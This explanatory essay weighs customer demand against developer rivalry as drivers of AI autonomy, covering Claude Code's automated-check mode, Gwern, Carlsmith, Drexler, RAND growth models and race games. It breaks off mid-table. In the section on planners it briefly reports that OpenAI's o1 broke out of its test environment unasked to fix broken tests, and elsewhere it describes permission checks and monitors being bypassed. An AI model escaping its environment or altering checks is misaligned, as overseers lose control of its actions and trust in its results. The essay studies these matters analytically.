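# Customer demand and developer rivalry as sources of pressure toward AI autonomy

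## The two pressures and how to tell them apart

AI developers are building systems that work for longer stretches and check in with people less often. A chatbot waits for a person after each answer, but some companies now leave coding assistants working overnight. People usually explain this change in one of two ways. Either customers want work done without having to watch it, or developers keep removing supervision as they race each other for capability and market share. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions about what would slow the trend.

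### A coding assistant that stops asking

Claude Code is a programming assistant from the American AI company Anthropic. It reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it used to ask the user for permission before acting. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each proposed action, blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and allows the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the assistant goes back to asking for permission. In October Anthropic said it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps.

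Users had given Anthropic plenty of reason to build the second version. They approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the assistant proposed, so they could be selective when a question seemed worth answering. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Gusto, a business customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of the prompts that they were drifting toward bypassing the checks.

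There are also signs of motives other than customer demand. The announcement compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's rival assistant, which has a similar mode. Auto mode is also the default for Anthropic's own staff, who aren't customers in the ordinary sense. Anthropic gives a safety reason too, reporting that the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did in its tests. That may explain why the company preferred auto mode to letting users switch everything off, but not why so many users wanted the prompts gone. All these figures come from a company defending its own product decision, and they are better evidence of what users did than of why Anthropic acted.

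### Autonomy, agents and tools

Autonomy means how much an AI system does, and for how long, without a person approving or directing its steps. A Claude Code user can approve every command, exempt certain kinds of command from approval, rely on the automated check, or turn off the checks entirely. Even with identical settings, a session that runs all night, as research agents do at the vehicle company Nuro, can be much more autonomous than one that runs for two minutes.

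An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal someone gave it. Tool AI informs or advises while a person decides and acts, as when a chatbot suggests a command and the programmer types it in. Claude Code with every permission prompt switched on has very little autonomy, but it is still an agent because it chooses the next step.

Customers who give an AI system more autonomy save the time people spend approving, watching and checking its work, and avoid the delays this causes. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, though the busiest programmers may be the most likely to turn it on.

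"Customer" can mean the buyer, who pays for the system and sets the terms of its use, or the user, who works with it. An individual subscriber is both. At Garner Health, however, the company chose for its employees, whatever they thought of the prompts. It made auto mode the default for all 550 of them through central settings, and an administrator could equally have switched it off for everyone.

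### Removing the rivals, then the customers

Customer pull is pressure toward autonomy that comes from what buyers and users will pay for or choose, and it would exist even with a single developer. Developer rivalry is pressure that exists only because a developer fears losing ground to another. We can tell them apart by asking whether the pressure would remain if the world had only one AI developer, and then whether it would remain if there were rival developers but no customer wanted unsupervised work.

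A programmer who is sick of pressing "approve" exerts customer pull, and would be just as sick of it if Anthropic had no competitors. If Anthropic dropped the prompts because it worried about programmers leaving for Codex, the pressure would be rivalry for customers, which requires both a competitor and programmers who care about prompts. A developer might also want agents that work unattended so that its own research moves faster than a competitor's, or so that investors and the public rate it above the competitor. This is rivalry for capability, and it can operate without any demand from outside customers.

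Some pressure toward autonomy would remain even if customer demand and developer rivalry were both removed. A lone developer whose customers were content with tool AI might still build agents out of curiosity, or get them as a by-product of training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that as developers train systems to be more effective, the systems tend to behave more like agents, whether or not anyone wants them to. If this is right, some of the trend toward autonomy depends on neither customer demand nor competition.

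The same supplement shows how easily the two pressures can be confused. It explains the industry's turn to agents this way: "Their users want it. Their investors are excited about it." The first sentence describes customer demand. The second sounds like rivalry, but investors may be excited because they expect customers to pay, in which case a monopolist's investors would be excited too.

The test can't show what share of the outcome each pressure caused. If users' impatience and the developer's fear of Codex were each enough to get auto mode built, removing either one would change nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that neither mattered. Rivalry for customers has the opposite problem. It requires both customer demand and rival developers, so removing either one stops it, and each looks wholly responsible. It seems more useful to ask how much autonomy would remain without one of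 the pressures than what percentage each contributed. Even then, the outcome may not reflect the strength of the demand, since a monopolist may know what its customers want and be slow to provide it because they have nowhere else to go.

### Cases that blur the line

Some pressures are hard to classify. One is adopter rivalry, the competition among firms that use AI, which makes each firm want more autonomous AI than it would otherwise choose. This pressure would persist if a single developer supplied all the firms, so by the test it counts as customer pull, even if the customers would rather not face it.

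A developer that uses its own agents for research is also its own customer. It may want to save its engineers' time, which it would want even without competitors, or to reach the next model before a competitor does. One agent can serve both purposes, so an outsider who sees only that the company uses the agent can't tell which motive led to its use.

Rivalry between states fits this distinction worst of all. A government that fears falling behind another may order autonomous systems for its armed forces, which the developer experiences as demand from a large customer. Or it may subsidise its domestic developers and relax the rules for them, which looks more like developer rivalry. Even if only one developer remained in the world, a government without a domestic developer would still fear falling behind. It is probably best to treat state rivalry as a separate source that can add to either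 pressure, and to ask in each case through which one it reached the company.

### An older argument about invention

Economists had a related argument in the 1960s and 1970s about where innovations come from. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes the two camps. Believers in technology push held that science drives technology, which then finds its applications, while believers in demand pull held that inventions follow from the needs of users and markets.

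The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand pull, mainly in a 1966 book. As *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) explains, he assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit. A bigger market should then attract more invention, partly because success pays better and partly because more inventive people run into the problems that need solving. Schmookler tested this by counting patents on capital goods, the equipment that industries use in production, and assigning each patent to the industry that would use it. Across as many as 23 industries, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents, and the relation was close to proportional. When he instead grouped patents by the industry that produced them and compared them with that industry's sales, the figure fell to about 43%. He attributed the drop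 to differences in technical knowledge, which made some industries better placed to invent, even though their inventions went to the industries where there was demand.

Scherer repeated the analysis with patents from 443 large American corporations and 245 manufacturing industries. The relation held but was weaker. Investment accounted for about 54% of the variation in capital-goods patents, and the comparable figures for industrial materials were 15 to 20%.

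Schmookler and Scherer also found different timing. Schmookler had found that patents followed investment after a lag. According to Nemet (2007), in *Policy and Innovation in Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, this lag was Schmookler's main reason for denying technical progress an independent role. Scherer found no lag. He thought this might be chance, or that corporate inventors might be anticipating demand before it had fully arrived. If they do, an invention that precedes visible demand may still be a response to demand.

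How far back a study looks can matter just as much. Nemet describes two American government studies from the 1960s that reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense traced 710 developments behind its weapons and other military systems, and attributed nearly 95% of them to a recognised defence need and 0.3% to undirected science. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded by studying 341 research events behind technologies such as the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and found that basic research became dominant when it looked back about thirty years. Each agency had a budget to defend, which probably influenced its findings.

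Mowery and Rosenberg made the most damaging criticism of demand pull in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979). They reviewed the studies most often cited in its favour and objected that these used "demand" to mean almost anything. Chidamber and Kon describe one example, a 1969 study in which market factors were the main stimulus for 45% of successful innovations and manufacturing factors for another 30%. The study counted both groups, three quarters of the innovations, as responses to demand. Human needs are almost endless, so an investigator can find one behind any product that sold. Mowery and Rosenberg wanted evidence of a shift in the demand curve, meaning that buyers would now take more of a product at the same price. They also objected, fairly, to studies that selected successful innovations and then found that these had met a need.

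Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand and technical opportunity are both necessary and must be present together, and the field largely came to agree. *Pushes and Pulls* (2013) traces the demand-pull model from its beginnings in the 1960s to its absorption into models with many causes, after which it largely disappeared from the literature. Later evidence also weighs against the simple demand-pull model. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that filings of the most influential wind-power patents fell steeply just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market for wind power.

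Developer rivalry differs from technology push, which concerns what science makes possible and would operate with one laboratory or fifty. The old dispute over technology push is useful here mostly for its warnings, such as the one against confusing need with demand. Programmers' dislike of interruptions shows a need. A quarter of sessions ran with prompts off, which is closer to evidence of demand because those users accepted some risk to avoid the prompts. Uptake of auto mode since August 2026 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic made the mode the default and stopped charging subscribers for the automated check at the same time. People may be using it because they want it, or because it was already on and free.

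### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different predictions, and separating the two forms of developer rivalry makes the differences clearer.

The order of events is one clue to which pressure is at work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the mode as a preview, presented it as less risky than an existing option that skipped permission checks. Users were therefore avoiding supervision before auto mode arrived, as customer pull predicts. But Anthropic had also built the earlier option, and a history that began there might support a different conclusion. Features that nobody requested are also hard to interpret, because people seldom ask for what they have never seen. It is better evidence of demand if they keep using such a feature, or pay for it, once they have it.

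The behaviour of a developer that believed its lead was secure would be a cleaner test, but such a developer may be hard to find.

AI developers might pause capability growth through a pacing agreement, a commitment to slow that growth so that safety work can keep up. Autonomy could still rise during such a pause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy that people give them. Customers could keep closing that gap with the models they already had, and so could developers competing for those customers. A pause would therefore help isolate the effect of rivalry over capability, but it wouldn't separate the effect of customer demand from that of rivalry for customers.

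| What to look at | Customer pull | Rivalry for customers | Rivalry for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Users avoid supervision, or pay to avoid it, before the feature appears | A competitor's launch or a loss of customers comes first | A competitor's research advance comes first, and in-house use may precede sale |
| Features customers did not ask for | Few, and developers drop the ones that go unused | Some, copied from competitors in case customers care | Many, and developers keep them even when few customers use them |
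| A developer with a secure lead | Goes on adding autonomy that customers will pay for | Eases off | Eases off |
| Autonomy during a pause in capability growth | Rises until the deployment overhang is gone | Rises, perhaps faster, since developers have less else to compete on | Mostly levels off |

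## The argument that customers would want autonomous AI even from a single developer

People were debating whether customers would want autonomous AI years before there was much of it to buy. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool works out which action would best serve some goal and shows the answer to a person, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. As long as programmers can separate these two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool by changing the last one. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. If he was right, customers who stay in charge lose little except the convenience of having the AI act for them.

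In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an online essay written mostly in the late 2010s, the independent researcher Gwern replied that this convenience is worth a lot and that the tool would also be less intelligent than the agent.

### Saving the human's time

The economic half of the essay starts from the premise that people consult a tool because they want a result. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and someone who asks which stock to buy wants the profit. They accept advice because they can't yet get the result directly. This would be true even if only one company sold route planners.

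Gwern next argues that human oversight limits how fast an AI can act. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slow parts come to take up most of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, better software can at most double the program's speed.

The human share of the total time also grows as the AI gets faster. In an invented example, an AI system works on a task for 60 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result, so dropping the check saves a seventh of the time. If a newer system does the same work in 6 minutes, the check is 10 of the 16 minutes, and dropping it saves more than 60%. Gwern expects that the time saved may eventually justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

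The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters left most of the play to the program but still helped it win by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games, and the human role shrank to preparing openings in advance. People who rely on a machine can also lose the skill they would need to check it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

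Chess probably makes the argument look stronger than it is, because everyone agrees on who won. In most paid work, customers haven't written down everything they want, and a person watching the work can notice when it is heading toward a result the customers wouldn't like. Amdahl's law also applies only to checks that a program has to wait for. If a supervisor reviews samples afterwards or sets limits in advance, the program loses hardly any time.

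Gwern's reasoning is stronger against step-by-step approval than against other kinds of control. The essay mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Gwern argues that no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, which made it hard for anyone to step in before the losses mounted. That seems right, but a firm can cap orders automatically, without anyone in the loop.

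### Learning by acting

Gwern puts more weight on the claim that agents will be more intelligent. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough time horizon for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses.

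The essay then describes where a system can benefit from making its own choices, such as choosing its own data. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, and each experiment shows only whether a sample melted. With random temperatures, it would need about a thousand experiments to locate the melting point within a thousandth of the possible range. If it picks each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form for a toy problem, and real problems are rarely that simple.

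A system can also choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing, and even how to design another network. Some successes are too rare to happen by chance. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, whereas an arm that tries its best guess and improves on it can eventually pick something up. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

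Gwern concedes that all this is harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. Gwern calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial, error and reward, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But Gwern claims that the eventual performance is better, and that the advantage probably grows as tasks get harder.

The learning argument has very little to do with autonomy. Nobody approved a network's choices about which part of a picture to examine in the first place, and a Go player can ask AlphaGo for a move and then place the stone by hand. The argument gives developers a reason to train systems the way one trains agents, but they can still sell the result as a tool.

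The exception is a system that has to act in the world to learn, because requiring human approval would slow its learning as well as its work. YouTube, for example, switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes account of how a recommendation affects later viewing. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The demand came from YouTube as the system's owner, and viewers had little say.

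Language models learned most of what they know from fixed collections of text that they didn't choose. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. This counts somewhat against the view that a system must act in order to become intelligent, although developers have since added a good deal of reinforcement learning. Language models fit the economic half of the essay better, since developers had a capable predictor and turned it into an agent because agents are useful.

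### Where the argument needs competition

According to Gwern, "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". The "we" and the "free market" should be considered separately, because only the free market involves competitors.

Some customers would want autonomous AI even if only one developer sold it. A person may want to travel without driving, and a firm may want its staff to spend less time checking the AI's work. Gwern also expects some people to choose agents simply because preferences differ.

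Other parts of the essay do rely on competition, but among the people who use AI. Gwern calls a world of tools an unstable equilibrium because users of agents will outcompete users of tools. In trading, for example, a faster program is valuable largely because other traders are slower, and many traders might not mind waiting for human approval if everyone had to. This adopter rivalry could be just as intense if one AI company supplied every trader.

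The essay's military example mixes two motives. Gwern describes the Pentagon sliding toward autonomous drones to stay ahead of Russia and China, which is state rivalry. But the US Air Force was also struggling to hire and keep enough drone pilots, which would be a reason to automate even if no rival had better drones.

The learning argument would also appeal to a lone developer, because better results from less data and less manual design are useful even without competitors, though a monopolist might be slower to pursue them. None of these steps requires a second AI developer, so the essay is really an argument about customer demand, even though it talks about competition.

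*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a market. In its example, the owner of a tool AI asks it for the best plan that uses the resources the owner controls. The AI itself may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan is likely to give it more to do, though the owner can still reject the plan.

### Why anyone would build a planner

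Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a more guarded account of the incentives. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was interested in systems that pursue objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. He was particularly concerned with planners that understand what they could do with more power, such as extra computing resources.

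He puts most weight on usefulness. Running a business or an experiment means choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations with little room for trial and error, and a system that can't do this will be of limited help.

Developers may also find it cheaper to train one general planner and adapt it than to automate tasks one at a time, especially where they have little data. Or planning might emerge in a sophisticated system whose designers never aimed for it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how OpenAI's o1 model, without being asked, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

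Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives, and explains why with an analogy. If people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Customers may likewise pay for finished work and get autonomy along with it. Even if they said they didn't want an unsupervised AI, their spending would still encourage developers to build one.

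However, a planner can be closely supervised, and Carlsmith explicitly allows for planners that only answer questions. His remarks on a company's chief executive are more relevant to autonomy. Several narrower systems could automate the executive's planning, with one proposing plans, another predicting their effect on earnings, a third predicting whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaking them into tasks. People could do some of these jobs, including the oversight. But Carlsmith thinks that as the systems get faster and more sophisticated, humans will increasingly slow the process down, which creates pressure to automate their jobs too. This resembles Gwern's point about delay.

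He is less confident than Gwern about how broadly the argument applies. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need much planning, and specialised systems may be better at many jobs. He also thinks people have often been wrong when predicting that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. He would find it very reassuring if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

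### Bounded services and cautious buyers

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the usefulness of general agents. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, including the development of new services. Customers could buy translation from one service and engineering design from another. Agents would be one class of product among many, and a general agent that did everything would "offer no compelling value" over the collection.

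Drexler also argues that it will often be economical for AI systems to ask people for advice, and that effective oversight adds value in design work. To the objection that people are slow, he answers that they can guide and monitor the work without taking part in its fast steps. He also sees little competitive incentive for organisations to hand strategic decisions to AI.

This is a good answer to the idea that efficiency requires a general agent with open-ended goals. It works less well against the argument that customers want fewer interruptions, because a service can have a narrow task and still run all night unsupervised. Bounded services can also combine to form an agent, as in Carlsmith's example of the chief executive.

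According to *Book Review* (2019), a discussion on the blog Slate Star Codex, Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build general agents, if only for amusement, and hopes that powerful AI services will by then be around to help keep people safe. On the reviewer's reading, automating every part of AI research would be possible but nobody's first choice. AI developers now use agents in their own research, and they seem keener on automating it than this reading suggests. Drexler later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

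Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on more commercial grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense, giving buyers their own reasons to keep people in charge. They think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI as machines take over more tasks. They also argue that firms have options between approving everything an AI does and approving nothing, such as auditing and monitoring the system or building in ways to stop it.

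Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. Organisations have to change their procedures and work out who is responsible for what, which takes longer than releasing a new model, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI is similar, demand for autonomy could exist for a long time before it shows up in sales.

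Their objection depends on the kind of work. A hospital and a programmer tidying up a test file can reasonably want very different amounts of supervision.

### When supervision is worth its cost

An invented example makes it possible to see what the disagreement turns on. A buyer can have an AI system do a task under supervision, which costs $32 in human time and computing and fails 2% of the time. An unsupervised run costs $7 and fails 10% of the time. If *L* is what a failure costs the buyer, the expected costs are:

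- Supervised: 32 + 0.02*L*
- Unsupervised: 7 + 0.10*L*

The buyer prefers no supervision when

7 + 0.10*L* < 32 + 0.02*L*

0.08*L* < 25

*L* < 312.50

Supervision costs an extra $25 per run and prevents eight failures in every hundred runs, so it pays for itself only if a failure costs more than $312.50. If a failure costs $100, the expected cost is $34 for a supervised run and $17 for an unsupervised one. Even a developer with no rivals could therefore charge this buyer up to $17 more per run for a system the buyer is allowed to run unsupervised.

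Now suppose the buyer bears only half the loss, and the rest falls on the buyer's own clients or on strangers. The buyer counts each failure as 0.5*L*:

0.08 × 0.5*L* < 25

*L* < 625

If a failure costs $500 in total, the buyer's expected cost is $37 with supervision and $32 without it, so the buyer stops supervising. This saves the buyer $5 but raises the expected cost to everyone, including the buyer, by $15, from $42 to $57.

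Better reliability raises the threshold if it narrows the gap between the two failure rates. If unsupervised failures drop from 10% to 6% while supervised failures stay at 2%, the threshold doubles to $625. If unsupervised failures drop to 4%, it reaches $1,250. At 2%, supervision prevents no failures, so a buyer who cares only about expected cost would never pay for it. If a better model instead halves both original rates, to 5% and 1%, the threshold is again $625. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it also closes the gap, but by raising the supervised failure rate.

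The example can accommodate the objections too. If a person's guidance makes the finished work worth $10 more, as Drexler might expect, supervision has a net cost of only $15 and the threshold falls to $187.50. With adopter rivalry, waiting for the supervisor may let a competing firm get ahead. If that adds $10 to the original $25 cost, the threshold rises to $437.50. Cheaper computing makes little difference if both runs use about the same amount of it, so a price war between AI developers would do little by itself to make buyers stop supervising.

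Real buyers rarely know these failure rates, and an average loss is a poor guide when one failure in a thousand could bankrupt the firm. The person who decides how much to supervise the AI may also not be the one who pays for the supervision. An employee who takes the blame for mistakes, but whose time the company pays for, may supervise far more than the company would like.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

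In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, asks how much AI autonomy might be worth to an entire economy. The paper compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and can multiply.

Both worlds use a standard growth model, in which output *Y* depends on physical capital *K*, technology *A* and the number of human workers *H*:

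- Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65
- Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *ωN*))^0.65

*N* is the number of AI agents, and *ω* is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, between one and ten. Society gets more agents by buying more computing hardware, while the number of people grows by well under 1% a year. Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. Agents also do their own research, and one agent may do as much research as twenty humans.

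Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045 with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise this average. At the median gap, with Tool World growing at 2% a year, Agent World's output would be only about 1.65 times as large after twenty years.

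Tool World slightly outperformed Agent World in roughly 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run many of them. Sytsma calls Agent World's general advantage unsurprising, because his model defines Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its population and removes that limit in Agent World.

Sytsma also assumes that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, that the economy adjusts without serious disruption, and that AI labour can substitute perfectly for human labour. His results are therefore closer to an upper bound on the benefits of agents than to a forecast. He calculates that choosing Tool World would still be justified if it brought safety or other benefits through 2045 worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much one dislikes risk.

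A customer never has to weigh that trade-off, though a government might. Much of the growth in the fastest runs comes from agents doing research, and other firms can use the resulting ideas. If a discovery is worth $1 million to the economy, but the firm whose agent made it can earn $50,000 before others copy it, the firm won't pay more than $50,000 for the agent.

Autonomous AI can also be worth more to a customer than to the economy as a whole. A trader may pay a lot for a program that mainly takes profits from slower traders. A firm that replaces an employee saves the wages even if that person never finds another job, but the economy then loses what the person would have produced.

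The largest gains in Sytsma's model also depend on changes that no single customer can make. Growth improves only slightly in runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, and rises sharply where they make up 90% or more. A firm considering a few agents will compare them with the AI tools it could have instead. Keep The Future Human, an online essay in favour of restricting AI development, predicts that such tools would still support an enormous industry.

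In the model, agents are valuable because they add to the workforce. Its equations leave out supervision, so they don't count the time people save by not having to approve the agents' work. In the invented example, autonomy is worth $17 a run to the buyer who would lose $100 from a failure, regardless of its effect on growth by 2045.

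## Economic models of rivalry between developers

A developer with no rivals would offer autonomous AI whenever customers paid enough to cover the cost of the AI's mistakes. Rivals can push a developer to offer it even when customers pay less than that. An invented game shows how, and provides terms for comparing economists' published models.

### A game between two developers

In a simple model, two AI developers each earn 10 from assistants that ask for approval before acting. Either can start offering an assistant that works unsupervised. This earns the developer an extra *d* from its own customers, but accidents are expected to cost it *c*, including compensation and lost trust. The developer also takes *s* from its rival as customers switch, unless the rival offers an unsupervised assistant too.

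A lone developer gains *d* − *c* by offering autonomy, so it does so when *d* is greater than *c*. A developer with a rival gains *d* + *s* − *c*, where *s* comes from customers it wins if the rival doesn't offer autonomy, or keeps if the rival does. Each developer therefore offers autonomy when *d* + *s* is greater than *c*, whatever it expects the other to do.

Suppose *d* is 2 and *s* is 3. If accidents cost 1, a lone developer offers autonomy and earns 11. Two rivals also offer it and earn 11 each, so competition makes no difference. If accidents cost 6, a developer that offered autonomy first would earn 9, and no developer offers it, with or without a rival.

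Competition decides the outcome when accidents cost 4. A lone developer would lose 2 by offering autonomy, so it doesn't. With two developers, A and B, the earnings are as follows, with A's first:

| | B keeps supervision | B offers autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps supervision | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| A offers autonomy | 11, 7 | 8, 8 |

Developer A earns 11 instead of 10 by dropping supervision if B keeps it, and 8 instead of 7 if B drops it. Both drop it and earn 8 each, instead of the 10 they would have earned by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Neither developer gains any of the other's customers. An enforceable promise to hold back, such as a pacing agreement that also covered autonomy, would let both keep earning 10.

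Only the developers are sure to lose here. Customers were willing to pay 2 more for autonomy and may value it at more. The game also leaves out people harmed by accidents that the developers never pay for.

### How the terms depend on customers

Customers switch to get autonomy only if they want it, so *s* depends on *d*. Suppose a developer takes 1.5 from its rival for every 1 that its own customers would pay extra. Two rivals then tolerate accident costs of up to 2.5*d*, while a lone developer tolerates only *d*. If *d* falls from 2 to 1, the lone developer's limit falls by 1 and the rivals' by 2.5. If customers don't value autonomy at all, both limits are zero. Rivalry for customers therefore amplifies the pressure from customer demand but can't replace it. Developers who wrongly believed that customers wanted autonomy might still race to offer it, but probably only until they saw that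 it didn't increase sales.

Rivalry for capability adds a term, *r*, for what a developer takes from its rival in research speed, investment or prestige by building agents. Both developers now build agents when *d* + *s* + *r* is greater than *c*. With *r* at 2, they build agents even when accidents cost 6. If no customer wanted agents, *d* and *s* would be zero, and the developers would still build them as long as accidents cost less than 2.

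Developers might not sell these agents, however. A developer can speed up its research with agents that only its own staff use. *r* therefore explains autonomy inside the company better than it explains the default settings in its products.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several advantages of moving early, which belong to different terms. Two of them depend on having customers. Users' corrections and habits supply data that improve the product, and an agent that has learned someone's preferences is hard to replace. A developer with better internal models can also build its next model faster, even without customers. Because a familiar agent is hard to replace, a customer who leaves early may be hard to win back, which suggests that *s* could grow as agents take on more.

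### A race without customers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of rivalry for capability, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

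Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its care by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* multiplied by the level of care, since a careless winner often gets a disaster. But the team also adds *ε* of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

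care = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are more careful when skill matters more (a high *µ*), and less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the same balance for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

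| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because it helps teams judge when cutting precautions is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting them, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts them to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take the risk, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

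The model assumes that all of the danger comes from rivalry, so it can't be used to measure how much rivalry contributes. The only drawback of precautions is that they make a team less likely to win the race, so a team on its own would choose complete safety. The model includes no customers who would pay a team to be less careful. It also covers precautions in general, of which supervision is only one. For example, a team could thoroughly test a very autonomous system, or supervise every step of a system it had barely tested.

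*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were not more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

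They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds more than 80% higher in the fullest versions of the analysis. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Every participant had an opponent, but someone playing alone might also have chosen unsafe development because it paid more immediately, just as a lone developer offers autonomy when *d* exceeds *c*.

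### Rivals that share the danger

In the invented game, each developer pays for its own accidents. In reality, a serious accident at one company could lead to new rules or public distrust for all of them. Suppose that offering autonomy brings a developer 2 and causes accidents costing 3, and that half of this cost falls on the other developer if there is one. A developer with no rival would bear the full 3, so it wouldn't offer autonomy. With two developers, each weighs the gain of 2 against only its own 1.5 share of the cost, so both offer autonomy even if no customer would ever switch. Each ends up with 9, which is 1 less than if neither had offered it.

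Neither developer acted out of fear of falling behind, so strictly speaking this isn't rivalry. But it would disappear if there were only one developer, so comparing one developer with several will overstate the effect of rivalry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes of haste. In its model, three AI companies each divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. A company that advances faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The model assigns no value to income from serving customers, so it contains something close to *r* and leaves out *d* and *s*. It covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field.

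| Situation | Computing spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
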